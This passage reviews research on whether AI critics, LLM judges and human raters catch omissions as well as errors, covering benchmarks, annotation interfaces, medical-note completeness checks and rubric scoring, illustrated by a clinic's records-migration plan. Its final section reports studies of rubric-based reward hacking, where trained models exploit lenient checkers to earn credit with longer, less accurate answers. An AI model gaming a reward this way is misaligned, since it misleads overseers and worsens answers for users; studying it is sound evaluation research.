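The wrong date and the missing trial would each lose the clinic ten hours, but only the date is worth reporting, because anyone can check it against the request. Checking whether a trial is missing means asking the technicians if they have already planned one. The missing backup is clearly worth reporting because the possible loss is so large. So a critic that follows this rule would report serious omissions and leave out modest ones, whether or not it has to quote anything.

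Trębacz and colleagues reverse these priorities for automated checks during training, accepting more false alarms to catch more errors. These checks can also use extra information about the task to enforce its instructions. Such a checker would be better able to detect the clinic's request for a week's notice to staff.

### Asking for the missing experiment

AI reviewers of scientific papers often have to look for missing material, because a common complaint about a paper is that it lacks a necessary experiment. But in *FLAWS* (2025), a model gets credit for finding an error only if one of the excerpts it returns overlaps with the marked error text. This rule prevents credit for vague criticism, but it doesn't suit an experiment that the paper never mentions.

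Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?*, used a freer format. Their benchmark, LimitGen, includes 1,000 examples made from 500 papers on language processing. GPT-4o altered the papers to introduce flaws of 11 kinds, and human annotators checked the results. Six of the kinds are omissions:

- too few competing methods for comparison
- too few datasets
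- no ablation study, which removes one component to measure what it contributes
- too few measures of performance
- too little analysis of the results
- important earlier research left out

The other five are mainly commissions, such as an unsuitable method or an inaccurate description of someone else's work.

The models didn't have to quote anything. They were also told which aspect of the paper to examine, such as its experimental design, and could name up to three limitations. GPT-4o still identified the right kind of flaw in only 52.0 percent of cases. MARG, a system in which several AI agents divide up the work, reached 68.1 percent, and human reviewers reached 86.0 percent. These averages combine missing experiments with wrong methods and bad citations, so they don't measure omissions alone. But models from 2024 missed many planted flaws even with no quotation requirement and a strong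 hint about where to look.

The figures may also overstate how well the models did. A reviewer could complain that every paper has too few comparisons and be right whenever that was the planted flaw. Xu and colleagues therefore gave each answer a second score, from 0 to 5, for how closely and specifically it matched the planted flaw. In cases where the reviewer identified the right kind of flaw, GPT-4o averaged about 2.6 and the human reviewers about 4.1.

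Giving GPT-4o material from related papers raised its success rate by 12.2 points. A reviewer who has read how other researchers tested similar methods knows better which experiments to expect. For the clinic's plan, one could similarly give the critic a few good plans for moving records, most of which would include a backup.

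## Do anchored comments steer human raters toward local defects?

People who write anchored comments have to choose a passage for each remark, so they may leave out remarks that fit no passage. People who read the comments before judging the answer may look more closely at the highlighted passages than at the rest.

A comment highlighting the wrong date in the clinic's plan might leave a rater more time to consider what else the plan needs, or it might make the rater feel that the review is finished. Most of the evidence on these effects comes from studies of student essays, résumés and machine translations, so it applies only indirectly to raters of AI answers.

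### Where writing tutors put their larger comments

*The Annotators' Perspective on Co-authoring with Structured Annotations* describes how five university writing tutors reviewed a four-page essay. Two marked a printout with a pen, and three used comments and tracked changes in Microsoft Word. They also had a mock email window for writing to the student. All five went through the essay at least twice. They corrected grammar in place on the first pass, then went back for larger matters such as the structure of the argument, which they wrote about at the end of the document or in the email.

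The tutors did raise global problems, but mostly outside the margin. If a tool had accepted only highlighted comments, they might have dropped those comments or attached them to a nearby sentence. One pattern in the study hints at the second possibility. When unsuitable language ran through the whole essay, a tutor would typically comment on the first example and tell the student to read through for more, which left the student to find the others without help.

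One tutor defined a code for a repeated problem, "WC" for "word choice", and wrote it wherever the problem occurred. In a second study in the same paper, eight graduate students sorted 42 ready-made annotations into groups, and 82 percent of the groups each covered one kind of problem, such as tone. Grouping lets a reviewer build a general criticism from local marks. It would help with an essay that has informal language on every page, but not with the clinic's missing backup, because there are no instances to group.

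The tutors may have started with grammar because it's hard to judge an argument before reading to the end, rather than because their comments were anchored. The study also had no comparison group. The researchers chose tutors, who review writing for a living, because less experienced writers tend to look only at syntax. A less experienced rater might therefore never make the second pass, whatever the format.

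*Effects of Interfaces for Annotation on Communication in a Collaborative Task* (Wojahn, Neuwirth and Bullock, 1998) found that the structure of the annotation interface affected both how many tasks collaborators discussed while revising and which types, according to *AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025). That alone doesn't tell us whether anchoring favors local problems, because the discussion could have shifted toward either local or global ones.

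*The Annotators' Perspective on Co-authoring with Structured Annotations* also reports Wojahn and colleagues' finding that people who had difficulty producing annotations often wrote brief ones with little elaboration. Raters could therefore underexplain whole-output errors even in a tool that allows general comments. An objection to the clinic's overall approach needs more explanation than a corrected date, so raters using a clumsy comment box are more likely to cut it short.

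### What makes reviewers discuss goals?

In *Framing Feedback*, Hicks, Pandey and colleagues (2016) ran three experiments on peer review, changing the setup of the task and counting what reviewers wrote about. None compared anchored with unanchored comments, but two measured comments on surface details separately from comments on the purpose of the work, which is close to the distinction we need.

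In one experiment, 84 university students reviewed an invented student's résumé. Half wrote in a single large text box. The others went through three pages, titled "layout", "language" and "content", each with a small text box beside the résumé. The second group wrote much more about whether the résumé would help its owner reach a professional goal (a large standardized difference of 1.16). Three assistants who didn't know which setup each reviewer had used also rated the second group's reviews more helpful.

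Hicks and colleagues suggest that reviewers with one long task dwell on surface features, while a fresh start makes them reconsider the task's purpose. That may be right, but the three pages also had titles, and the title "content" probably encouraged comments on something other than fonts. The experiment can't separate the effect of dividing the task from the effect of naming its parts. Still, reviewers wrote more comments on goals in three small boxes than in one big box, so just giving them plenty of room isn't the best way to get general remarks.

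The other experiment used a website design for a fictional ocean conservation group. The 219 participants, recruited online, all looked at the finished design first. While they wrote their reviews, some saw a hand-drawn sketch of it, some saw a wireframe (a plain diagram of the layout), and the rest saw the finished design again. Reviewers who saw the sketch averaged 0.61 comments on the site's broader purpose and how people would use it, compared with 0.41 for the wireframe and 0.34 for the finished design.

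The researchers also told some participants what the student designer was trying to achieve, which made no significant difference. This is a little surprising, because a reviewer who knows the goal should be better at judging whether the design meets it. It suggests that adding the clinic's aims to a rater's instructions may not be enough to make the rater think about them. However, the designer's stated goal was to interest people in the ocean and in conservation, which anyone could have guessed from the site. The clinic's request contains facts that a rater couldn't guess, such as the opening date.

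In both experiments, the reviewers who wrote more about goals wrote longer reviews, with about as much on surface details as everyone else. This is evidence against the idea that small comments always crowd out large ones. If reviewers had a fixed amount of attention, those who commented more on goals should have commented less on fonts and colors. A rater with a strict time limit, or a critic limited to five comments, might still have to choose between the two kinds of comment.

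The remaining experiment tested the effect of giving a score, which is a rater's usual job. Fifty-three people applying to graduate school reviewed one another's application essays. All of them commented on the thesis, the evidence and the conclusion, and about half also had to rate each of these from 1 to 5. The reviewers who gave ratings offered more explanations for their suggestions (2.60 per review compared with 2.03) and more praise. But their reviews were shorter, averaging 126 characters compared with 336, and independent readers found them less helpful.

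Hicks and colleagues think the scale made reviewers feel they had to justify a grade. If so, asking raters for a score may change their comments. Developers who want both scores and comments should therefore be careful about relying on tests of a comment format in which volunteers gave no scores.

### Marking errors before giving a score

Error Span Annotation is the most direct test of the opposite view, that marking local errors helps people judge the whole. Annotators mark errors before giving an overall score. Kocmi and colleagues chose this order so that annotators would already have looked for errors, and could see all of them highlighted, when they chose a score. The researchers expected these scores to be more accurate than scores given without any marking.

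They tested the method on English-to-German output from 12 translation systems and on a human translation. Two separate groups of annotators used Error Span Annotation, and a third used MQM, which also requires a category for each error. For the method with no marking, they took scores from an earlier evaluation of the same passages. They compared all of these with another earlier evaluation, in which experienced professionals had used MQM.

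Marking errors before scoring was clearly better for ranking whole systems. The 13 sets of translations form 78 pairs, and Error Span Annotation ordered 74 of them (94.9 percent) the same way the professionals did. The repeated MQM evaluation did equally well, and scoring without marking did significantly worse.

For individual passages, the differences were smaller. This table gives the rank correlation with the professionals' scores, which would be close to 0 if the two sets of scores were unrelated and higher the more often they put passages in the same order:

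| How the score was produced | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Overall score after marking, first group | 0.227 |
| Overall score after marking, second group | 0.250 |
| Sum of the first group's marks | 0.170 |
| Sum of the second group's marks | 0.236 |
| Overall score without marking | 0.209 |
| Sum of marks in the repeated MQM evaluation | 0.189 |

All of these correlations are low, and those for scores given after marking errors are only 0.02 to 0.04 higher than those for scores given without marking. The scores without marking also came from different annotators in a different campaign, so the marking may not explain the difference. The choice of annotators clearly mattered in this study. The professionals marked 3.37 errors per passage, while the annotators in the repeated MQM evaluation marked 0.53 with the same error scheme.

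A bigger difficulty for our question is that the standard of accuracy was itself a sum of marked errors. If marking makes people overlook a stiff or badly organized passage, the professionals would have overlooked it too, and a method that missed the same problems would have seemed more accurate. A fair test would need a standard that doesn't depend on marks, such as whether readers of the translation understood it.

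The human translation offers one such check, if we assume, as Kocmi and colleagues do, that it should come first. It ranked clearly ahead of every system when professionals marked errors, but only in the second group when evaluators gave scores without marking. The researchers suggest that people who only give scores react more strongly to problems of fluency and style, which made up 60 percent of the errors the professionals marked in the human translation. If so, marking errors made evaluators less preoccupied with style. Zhang and colleagues found nearly the reverse with novels, where professional translators preferred the human version far more often in their overall scores than in their error marks. Style is a large part of literary translation, so a method that discounts it may work well on ordinary text and badly on fiction.

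### Scores that go beyond the marks

The annotators' overall scores also contained information that their marks didn't. In both groups, the overall scores agreed with the professionals better than the sum of the annotators' marks did. The second group marked more than twice as many errors per passage as the first (1.00 compared with 0.45) but gave a slightly higher average score (84.5 compared with 81.8), so the annotators weren't just subtracting points for each error they marked.

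The study's attention checks suggest the same thing. The researchers replaced part of some translations with random words, turning "He postponed the meeting again yesterday" into "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense", and showed each annotator both versions at different times. With Error Span Annotation, annotators gave the damaged version the lower score in 86 percent of cases but marked the damaged words in only 56 percent. In at least 30 percent of cases, then, they scored the damaged version lower without marking the planted error.

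The average dropped from 79.5 to 52.6, which is too much to explain by chance. Some of those lower scores probably are chance, since people rarely score the same passage identically twice. The annotators using MQM marked the damaged words more often, in 76 percent of cases, but gave the damaged version a worse total in only 78 percent. MQM calculates its score from the marks, so an error that nobody marks can't affect it.

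This is encouraging for rating AI answers, as long as the rater gives the score and the form doesn't calculate it. But the rater still has to notice a flaw such as the missing backup, and the attention checks didn't measure how often that would happen. The planted errors were nonsense words in the middle of a sentence, which are very easy to spot, and none was an omission.

The "overall" score is also narrower than its name suggests, because annotators saw the whole document but scored it one passage at a time, and the system's result was the average of those scores. If a document called the same person by two different names in distant paragraphs, annotators could record the error only by lowering the score of one of those paragraphs. The clinic's plan is short enough to count as one passage, but a ten-page report would be split into several.

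Annotators took a median of 29 seconds per passage with Error Span Annotation and 38 seconds with MQM, even though Error Span Annotation also asked for a score. It was faster mainly because annotators didn't have to classify each error. There are no times for scoring without marking errors, so we don't know how much time the marking takes.

### Reading comments in the margin

Unlike these annotators, a rater who works with an AI critic starts with passages the critic has already highlighted. Lou and colleagues tested how people use AI comments. Their system sends a document and a request, such as "identify locations of verb tense disagreements", to OpenAI's GPT-4o and shows the replies as comments attached to passages in Microsoft Word. They compared it with an ordinary chat window beside the document.

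The participants were 22 university students who revised essays, not rated them. Each revised four sample essays from the ACT, an American college admissions test, that had received average grades. With each interface, they spent up to eight minutes on grammar, word choice and style in one essay, and up to eight minutes on argument, flow and organization in another. The software recorded what they copied and pasted and how much of each essay they changed.

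Lou and colleagues conclude that anchored comments led to "more targeted revisions". In their data, this means that participants pasted less text at a time and, in one of the two tasks, changed less of the essay:

| Task | Measure | Chat | Anchored comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar and style | Words per paste | 199.1 | 35.2 |
| Grammar and style | Share of essay changed | 22.5% | 6.8% |
| Argument and organization | Words per paste | 185.8 | 68.9 |
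| Argument and organization | Share of essay changed | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The smaller number is probably an improvement in the grammar task. The chat model tended to return a rewritten passage or essay, and participants who pasted it in also changed sentences that were already fine. One participant said of using the chat window, "I kind of just copy-pasted the whole revised essay".

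The last row is the most relevant to whole-output errors. If anchored comments had kept people's attention on small defects, they might have made much smaller changes when the task was to fix the argument. The researchers detected no such difference. This is weak evidence against the worry about local defects, because with only 22 participants they could easily have missed a moderate difference. The share of the essay that changed is also a poor measure of what got fixed, since someone who corrects many small errors may change as much text as someone who adds the missing half of an argument.

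The paper concludes that the revisions were comparable in quality, but it reports no measure of quality. Participants rated their own performance about equally with both interfaces, but self-ratings don't show how good the revisions were. We therefore can't tell whether the people who read anchored comments left more or fewer problems in the essays.

The two conditions also differed in more than the position of the comments. In the chat condition, participants got replies averaging about 300 words, often with ready-to-paste text. In the anchored condition, they got an average of 14.5 comments of about 29 words each. Short suggestions in a numbered list might have had much the same effect as those in the margin.

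### More effort, but on what?

Participants found anchored comments much harder to work with than chat. On a standard workload questionnaire, they rated mental demand at 80.7 with anchored comments and 51.8 with chat, and effort at 73.0 and 41.4. With anchored comments, they also felt more in control of the revision and were much more likely to consider themselves its main contributor. In interviews, several said they had to decide on each suggestion separately instead of accepting everything at once.

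Lou and colleagues consider the extra effort useful because it discourages people from accepting AI suggestions without thinking. This is a reason to show raters anchored critiques, since a critic's comments are sometimes wrong.

The same effort could be a disadvantage when the critic has missed something. Participants spent about as long on each task with either interface, roughly seven to seven and a half minutes, so the extra work had to fit into the same time. A rater who spends that time judging fourteen comments has less left to look for problems that none of them mentions. Lou and colleagues didn't measure this, and their instructions for half the tasks told participants to look at the argument and organization, which a rater may not be told to do.

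The system's design also limits what a reader can learn from it. GPT-4o must supply an exact quote from the essay with every comment, and the software discards any comment whose quote it can't find. A remark such as "the essay never considers the other side" can therefore appear only if the model attaches it to an existing sentence. The researchers acknowledge that their prototype often chose very small passages when larger ones would have been better. For future versions, they suggest attaching a comment to several places and using chat for broader guidance.

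Better support for general comments can help readers as well as writers. *The Annotators' Perspective on Co-authoring with Structured Annotations* cites an earlier experiment by Zheng and colleagues, in which people worked through a document's annotations faster and more accurately when the document contained grouped annotations, with remarks about each group, than when the general remarks came in a separate email. This supports keeping whole-answer comments next to the anchored ones instead of in another window, but it doesn't show whether readers found problems that nobody had annotated.

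### Do highlights hide what they leave out?

None of these studies had people read another reviewer's highlights and then judge work that also had a known flaw outside them. A rater faces this situation when the critic has found the wrong date but missed the backup. McAleese and colleagues asked people to judge AI answers with the help of CriticGPT's anchored critiques, but they compared critics, not ways of presenting the same critique.

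An experiment could test this using answers with two known flaws and a critique that mentions only one. Some raters would see the comment attached to its passage, some would see the same words in a plain list, and some would see no critique. The researchers would count how many raters in each group found the flaw the critique left out.

The group without a critique is essential, because a rater might stop searching after reading any comment, anchored or not. Suppose half the raters with no critique notice the missing backup, but only a quarter do in each of the other groups. The critique itself would then be the cause, and removing the highlights wouldn't help. If half the raters with the plain list noticed it and only a quarter of those with the highlights did, the cause would be the anchoring. The raters should also give an overall score, since Kocmi and colleagues' results suggest that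 people sometimes react to an error without marking it.

The experiment should also vary the type of the second flaw, testing omissions separately from errors that are visible but unmarked. Doctors who read scans with software that marks suspicious areas face a similar risk, and research on them could help us predict what raters will do. But a tumor that the software fails to mark is still visible in the scan, so a doctor who looks over the whole image might see it. That makes it comparable to a second wrong date elsewhere in the clinic's plan, but not to the missing backup.

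## Does checking against a list recover what an open search for flaws misses?

A rater whose list includes "backup" only has to look for one in the clinic's plan, without having to think of it first. The most thorough test of this idea comes from medicine, where "AI scribes" listen to consultations and draft the doctor's notes. Omissions made up 54 to 86 percent of all errors in three published audits of such notes. Those figures appear in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, in which Sebastian Fox and three co-authors at Composo, a company that builds evaluation software, measured whether AI judges detect facts missing from a note.

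The judges read the transcript of a consultation and the note. They didn't have to quote the note, so they missed omissions because they failed to detect them, not because they had no passage to quote.

### Five hundred notes with one planted error

The researchers needed notes in which they knew exactly what was missing. Public collections pair consultations with notes written by clinicians, but all 98 of the notes they audited disagreed with their own transcript on at least one important point, and the average was between 7 and 11. So they built their own answer key:

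1. A model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing any note, and supported each fact with a quotation.
2. Three more model calls looked for unsupported facts, trivial ones, and ones that could only have come from somewhere else.
3. The researchers used the list to repair the clinician's note. The repaired version became the "clean twin".
4. They removed one fact from the clean twin, or added or altered one, to make the flawed note.

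The first step seems to work well. On consultations the team wrote itself, it recovered 646 of the 650 facts the human authors had listed.

Removing a fact was harder, because about a third of the facts in the clean notes appeared more than once. When the researchers tried to delete every trace of a fact, a panel of models accepted only 71 of 126 attempts. So they also made pairs in which the note kept a fragment of the fact or a complete second statement of it. The collection has 298 omissions and 202 commissions, and the main tests use 495 of these 500 pairs.

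### Ranking a note and flagging it

Fox and colleagues tested the judges in two ways. In the ranking test, a judge separately scores a flawed note and a clean version of the same note. The result is the share of pairs in which the flawed note gets the lower score, plus half the share of ties, so 0.5 is chance level. In the flagging test, the judge sees one note and either flags it or doesn't, as it would in a hospital, where no clean version exists. The detection rate on the flagging test means little without the false-alarm rate.

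The researchers tried eight judge designs, covering every combination of three choices. Each judge checked either only whether the transcript supported the note, or also whether the note was complete. It gave either a yes or no answer or a score from 0 to 10. It answered either once or eight times, with the eight answers combined.

In the ranking test, the eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on commissions and between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. The best one ordered 43 percent of the omission pairs correctly, tied 41 percent, and ranked the note that was missing a fact higher in the other 16 percent. On single notes, it flagged 8.3 percent of those with an omission and 6.5 percent of the clean ones. The two yes/no designs with a question about completeness flagged 40 to 42 percent of the notes with omissions, but also about 32 percent of the clean notes.

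Part of this difference could come from how the researchers made the pairs, since all the commissions date from an earlier round than most of the omissions. But the gap grew slightly when they counted only the newer omissions. It also appeared when a Gemini-family model judged the notes with two of the same prompts, scoring about 0.95 on commissions and 0.55 to 0.68 on omissions. Doctors may not share this weakness, because in an earlier experiment with AI-drafted messages to patients they caught roughly a quarter to a third of the planted errors of either kind.

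### What didn't help

Three changes each improved the ranking of omissions by about 0.04 to 0.05 on average: asking about completeness, using a numerical score, and asking eight times. None of them made the judge useful for flagging individual notes.

Changing the wording had a similar effect. The judge that Composo uses in its product came with the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting the line didn't help, but replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 16.4 to 25.6 percent. False alarms stayed at 12.1 percent, above the 10 percent that the researchers consider usable.

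They also tried GEPA, a program that rewrites a prompt, tests the new version and keeps it if it scores better. The winning prompts showed no reliable gain on consultations the program hadn't seen.

### List the facts, then check each one

Two methods did better, and both replace the question "is anything missing?" with many smaller ones. In the first, a pipeline the researchers designed, one model call lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and another removes weak items and grades the rest by severity. The judge then checks whether each remaining fact is in the note, and the pipeline flags the note if any fact graded critical is missing.

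The other method is a single prompt that GEPA wrote in an early search. It tells the judge to list the transcript's facts and look for each in the note. The prompt did poorly at first because the judge had no room to reason before answering. When given that room, the judge scored nearly all clean notes 10 out of 10, so the researchers could flag any note that scored lower.

| Method | Ranking, omissions | Ranking, commissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
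|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight designs | 0.634 | 0.939 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Ordinary checklist judge | 0.647 | 0.744 | 67.7% | 50.9% |
| Pipeline | 0.795 | 0.661 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| GEPA's prompt, with reasoning | 0.670 | 0.978 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

If 150 of 1,000 notes had an omission, the pipeline would flag about 37 of them, along with 23 clean notes. GEPA's prompt would flag about 55 of the notes with omissions and 53 clean ones. Both methods miss most omissions, but they catch a larger share of the critical ones, 40 percent for the pipeline and 59 percent for the prompt.

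When each consultation has only one note, the pipeline costs about $0.45 a note, ten times as much as the prompt. The pipeline names the missing fact, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, while the prompt returns only a score below 10, so someone has to reread the note to find out why.

### Why the ordinary checklist did so badly

The checklist judge in the table also worked from a list, which had about 25 questions. It wrote them from the transcript and answered each one, but it ranked omissions barely better than an open question did, and it flagged half of the clean notes.

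Another method used a fuller list of about 62 facts per consultation, which helped with ranking (it scored 0.817 on omissions). But it treated every missing fact as a fault, so it flagged 98.7 percent of the clean notes. Good notes leave out many things that a patient says, so a checker needs criteria for which omissions matter as well as a list of facts to look for.

Averaging the verdicts also loses information. Clean notes contained 95.3 percent of the pipeline's listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9 percent. The difference is small because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes the average. On notes set aside for testing, the rule about critical facts caught 20.6 percent of omissions, while a cutoff on the average caught 7.6 percent with the same number of false alarms.

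To find out how much the list contributed, the researchers gave it to an ordinary judge and still asked for one score. The judge's ranking of omissions improved from 0.570 to 0.634. A simpler version of the pipeline, which gave a separate verdict on each fact in a similar list, reached 0.786. So the list accounts for about a third of the improvement and the separate verdicts for the rest, though the 0.634 comes from a single run.

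### How much of this is a lack of reasoning?

The eight main judges ran with reasoning turned off and a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer. The researchers chose these settings to match the budgets companies use in practice, so the results describe judging under these limits rather than the best a model can do.

Turning reasoning on raised the ranking score of a plain prompt from 0.570 to 0.670, about half the distance to the simpler pipeline's score. GEPA's prompt improved from 0.546 to 0.669, while a carefully written prompt with eight worked examples hardly improved. A judge with both reasoning and the fact list reached 0.699. Reasoning also helped with errors of commission, so it didn't close the gap between those and omissions.

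The researchers ran these tests with prompts they had already chosen and never ran GEPA's search with reasoning turned on, so a better single prompt may exist. The choice of model also matters. The Gemini-family judge, which can't run without reasoning, flagged about 20 percent of notes with omissions with a plain prompt, at a false-alarm rate below 4 percent.

### Facts that appear somewhere else

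Neither method could detect a missing statement when the note still stated the same fact elsewhere. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 such notes, and GEPA's prompt flagged four, about the rate at which it flagged clean notes.

It is debatable whether these notes are flawed, since they still contain the information. But in 55 of the 61 such pairs in the whole collection, the remaining statement was under a different heading. A doctor who looks for an examination result under "Examination" won't find it if it appears only in the reasoning behind the diagnosis.

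The clinic's plan could mislead a checker in a similar way. Suppose it had an eighth line, "If anything goes wrong, restore the backup", but still no step for making one. A checker looking for that step might see the word "backup" and conclude that the plan includes it.

### Can we trust the company's own test?

The authors' company builds evaluation tools, and they tested the judge from its existing product as well as the pipeline they recommend. That judge did badly, scoring 0.518 at ranking omissions. They released the prompts and judgements, except for material containing the commercial scribes' text.

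A more serious problem is that the pipeline resembles the way the researchers built the test, since both start by listing the facts in the transcript. The researchers reply that the 62-fact method used different prompts and ranked omissions equally well on the same notes, which makes it unlikely that the pipeline benefited from shared wording. But the 62-fact method also lists the transcript's facts, so it can't show that a clinician would call the same things omissions. A doctor sided with the pipeline on all ten notes where it disagreed with an ordinary judge, but that doctor was a co-author, and no outside clinician has checked the omissions themselves.

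On 261 real notes from commercial scribes, the pipeline flagged 52 percent of those with a verified omission and 22 percent of those without. GEPA's prompt flagged 85 and 44 percent, respectively. After the researchers chose a new cutoff for the prompt, it caught 32 percent with a 5 percent false alarm rate, while the best of the eight designs caught 30 percent with a 10 percent false alarm rate. The prompt's advantage was much smaller than on the constructed notes. When the pipeline flagged a note with a verified omission, it named the right fact about three-quarters of the time.

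### An independent result

In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), DeLucia, Huang and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University used different data to test three models as judges of whether a chatbot's medical answer was complete. They measured AUC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one, so 0.5 is again chance. Excluding one case, the AUCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.66.

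They tried a three-point scale, a five-point scale and a checklist made for each question. They conclude that finer scales and worked examples only made the judges more likely to call an answer incomplete. This is mostly right, but one model's AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.63 when they added examples to the three-point scale.

The checklist results depended heavily on who wrote the lists. The AUC was 0.50 or 0.51 on one dataset, where a model wrote them, and 0.85 to 0.93 on HealthBench, where clinicians did. DeLucia and colleagues exclude the HealthBench result as circular, because GPT-4.1 had used the same lists to decide which answers were complete. The result does suggest that different models given the same list mostly agree about which items an answer contains, but it can't show that the list has the right items.

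Judges also sometimes agreed with clinicians' verdicts for different reasons. When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they cited the same omission in only 24.6 percent of cases and entirely different ones in 30.2 percent. These figures are approximate because a model sorted the cases. In one example, a clinician objected that an answer about exercise in pregnancy didn't warn against weights that could fall on the abdomen. The judge instead cited missing advice on when to stop exercising. A writer who followed the judge's comment would lengthen the answer and still leave out the warning.

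This supports the finding that judges are poor at open questions about completeness. But the study had no planted errors of commission, so it can't confirm that judges find those easier to catch than omissions.

### A list for the clinic

For a medical note, the transcript contains every fact the checker will look for. The clinic's request is a poorer source because the clinic never asked for a backup.

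The list therefore needs a second part, covering what any move of patient records should include. Someone has to write it before looking at the plan, so that the plan doesn't influence what they think of. A short version might look like this:

| Item | Source | Does the plan include it? |
|---|---|---|
| The new system opens on Monday 8 June | Request | No, line 7 has 15 June |
| Staff hear about the move by 1 June | Request | No |
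| Someone copies the old records before the typing starts | Good practice | No |
| Someone checks the new entries for mistakes | Good practice | Yes, line 3 |
| Reception can see Saturday's appointments | Good practice | Yes, line 6 |

Checking the third row reveals the missing backup. If the list marks a backup as critical, its absence alone is enough to flag the plan. The critic can report the omission without quoting the plan.

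The last row is wrong because line 4 closes the system that line 6 relies on. A checker that looks for one item at a time may stop at line 6, so it can miss an error that spans more than one line even though the list covers the subject.

### Who writes the list?

If a model writes the list, a person can review it, but people seem to correct these lists more readily than they extend them. In *CLR-voyance* (2026), clinicians reviewed AI-written items for judging answers about hospital patients. They marked about 11 percent of the completeness items as irrelevant and reworded 2.4 percent, but added none. For accuracy, they added items equal to 5.3 percent of the original number. The completeness items may simply have been good, but we would also expect this result if a missing item is as hard to notice in a list as in an answer.

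Another source is comments that experts have already written. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) had a model turn comments on highlighted passages into general rules. They tested the rules by asking a model to predict an expert's comment on a new passage, and scored each prediction from 0 to 10. The average score over nine tasks rose from 2.90 without the rules to 4.93 with them. Much of the increase came from tasks with artificial documents and comments. On real reviews of research proposals, the score rose only from 3.00 to 3.42.

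Rules learned this way can include only what reviewers attached to a passage. If the clinic's reviewers had always raised missing backups in a general comment or a phone call, backups wouldn't be on the list. The test couldn't reveal this gap, because Yoshida and colleagues gave the model the passage and asked only what the expert had said about it.

The writer also has to decide how much each item matters. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of the same details without guidance, the models agreed barely more often than by chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement). With a written guide, kappa was 0.66, although the two tests used different models and details. Some schemes set part of the weighting in advance. GAMUT, described in *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), deducts more for a contradiction than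 for an omission. That would be a poor rule for the clinic, which can recover more easily from a wrong date than from losing its records.

### Errors nobody expected

A list of what an answer should contain may not help catch a dangerous extra sentence. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took medical answers by OpenAI's o3 and had another model insert one error into each. Twelve clinical reviewers examined a sample, and in 80 percent of their reviews they said the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The researchers then scored the original and altered answers against the rubrics from three medical benchmarks.

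The most common result was a tie. On HealthBench, whose rubrics have about 11 items per question, the original beat the damaged version only slightly more often than chance (0.599 on the same kind of ranking test). On HealthBench Professional, which has about two items per question, the result was close to chance. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high did not change the score.

Items written for a particular question worked better than general ones (0.61 compared with 0.54). With a general item such as "the answer is medically accurate", the judge still has to think of what might be wrong, as in an open search. A specific item helps only if it names the fact that the error changes.

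Farrow and colleagues added a rubric item for each type of error they had planted. The new items caught 90.6 percent of the invented evidence, but they also often flagged real studies as invented, especially recent ones. Searching the web for support caught about 78 percent of the errors in a set where the rubric had given the original answer and the version with the error the same score. The search also flagged claims as unsupported in 55.3 percent of the original answers, but nobody checked how many of those claims were wrong.

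The pipeline for medical notes has the same weakness. Its ranking score for commissions was 0.661, lower than any of the eight ordinary designs scored. If someone added "delete the old records on Friday night" to the clinic's plan, every item on the list could still get the same verdict. Software that checks a list therefore still needs to run alongside a judge that reads the text itself.

### Item scores and overall judgement

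Despite these limits, developers have good reasons to use lists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) argues that a single overall score doesn't show why an answer received it and can depend on superficial features, while separate items show what the answer did and didn't do. But *RubricEval* (2026) points out that the total is only as accurate as the verdicts on the items. A model trained to raise the total will learn to exploit incorrect verdicts.

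Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this happens. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using rubric scores as the reward. GPT-4o-mini checked the rubric items in some runs, and three stronger models later checked them again. At each stage of training, they looked at the items for which the model had just begun to get credit. In medicine, with GPT-4o-mini as the checker, all three stronger models rejected 39 percent of these items early in training and 65 percent later. With a better checker, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

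The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. The checker gave full credit when an answer met only part of an item, when it only implied something it had to state, or when it addressed the right subject but didn't make the required point. In the clinic's plan, a checker making the third mistake might accept "open the new system to all staff" as notice to staff.

Even with the stronger checker, judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the answers from before training. Training had made the answers more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and wordier. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics mostly rewarded the presence of content, though their evidence for this is a correlation.

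*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) puts much of the blame on addition. If item i has weight wᵢ, and sᵢ is 1 when the answer meets the item and 0 when it doesn't, the usual reward is:

reward = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Missing a vital item lowers the reward no more than missing any other item of the same weight, and a few easy items can make up for the loss. The researchers tested this before any training by editing answers to 300 medical cases. Naming one more relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9, about as much as simply rephrasing the answer changed it.

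Training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on this reward raised its score on HealthBench's detailed items from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on a separate set of items, which doctors had written about whether the response suits the patient, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Told only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' items for that case. Cutting the answers by 42 percent left the second score unchanged, so length alone didn't cause the drop.

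Two judges also compared the answers without any rubric:

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model | GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Both judges found that training on lists clearly improved writing. In the science row, two capable models reached opposite conclusions about the same answers, which is a reason to be cautious about overall judgements. No clinicians took part in these comparisons, although doctors had written the items used for the second score.

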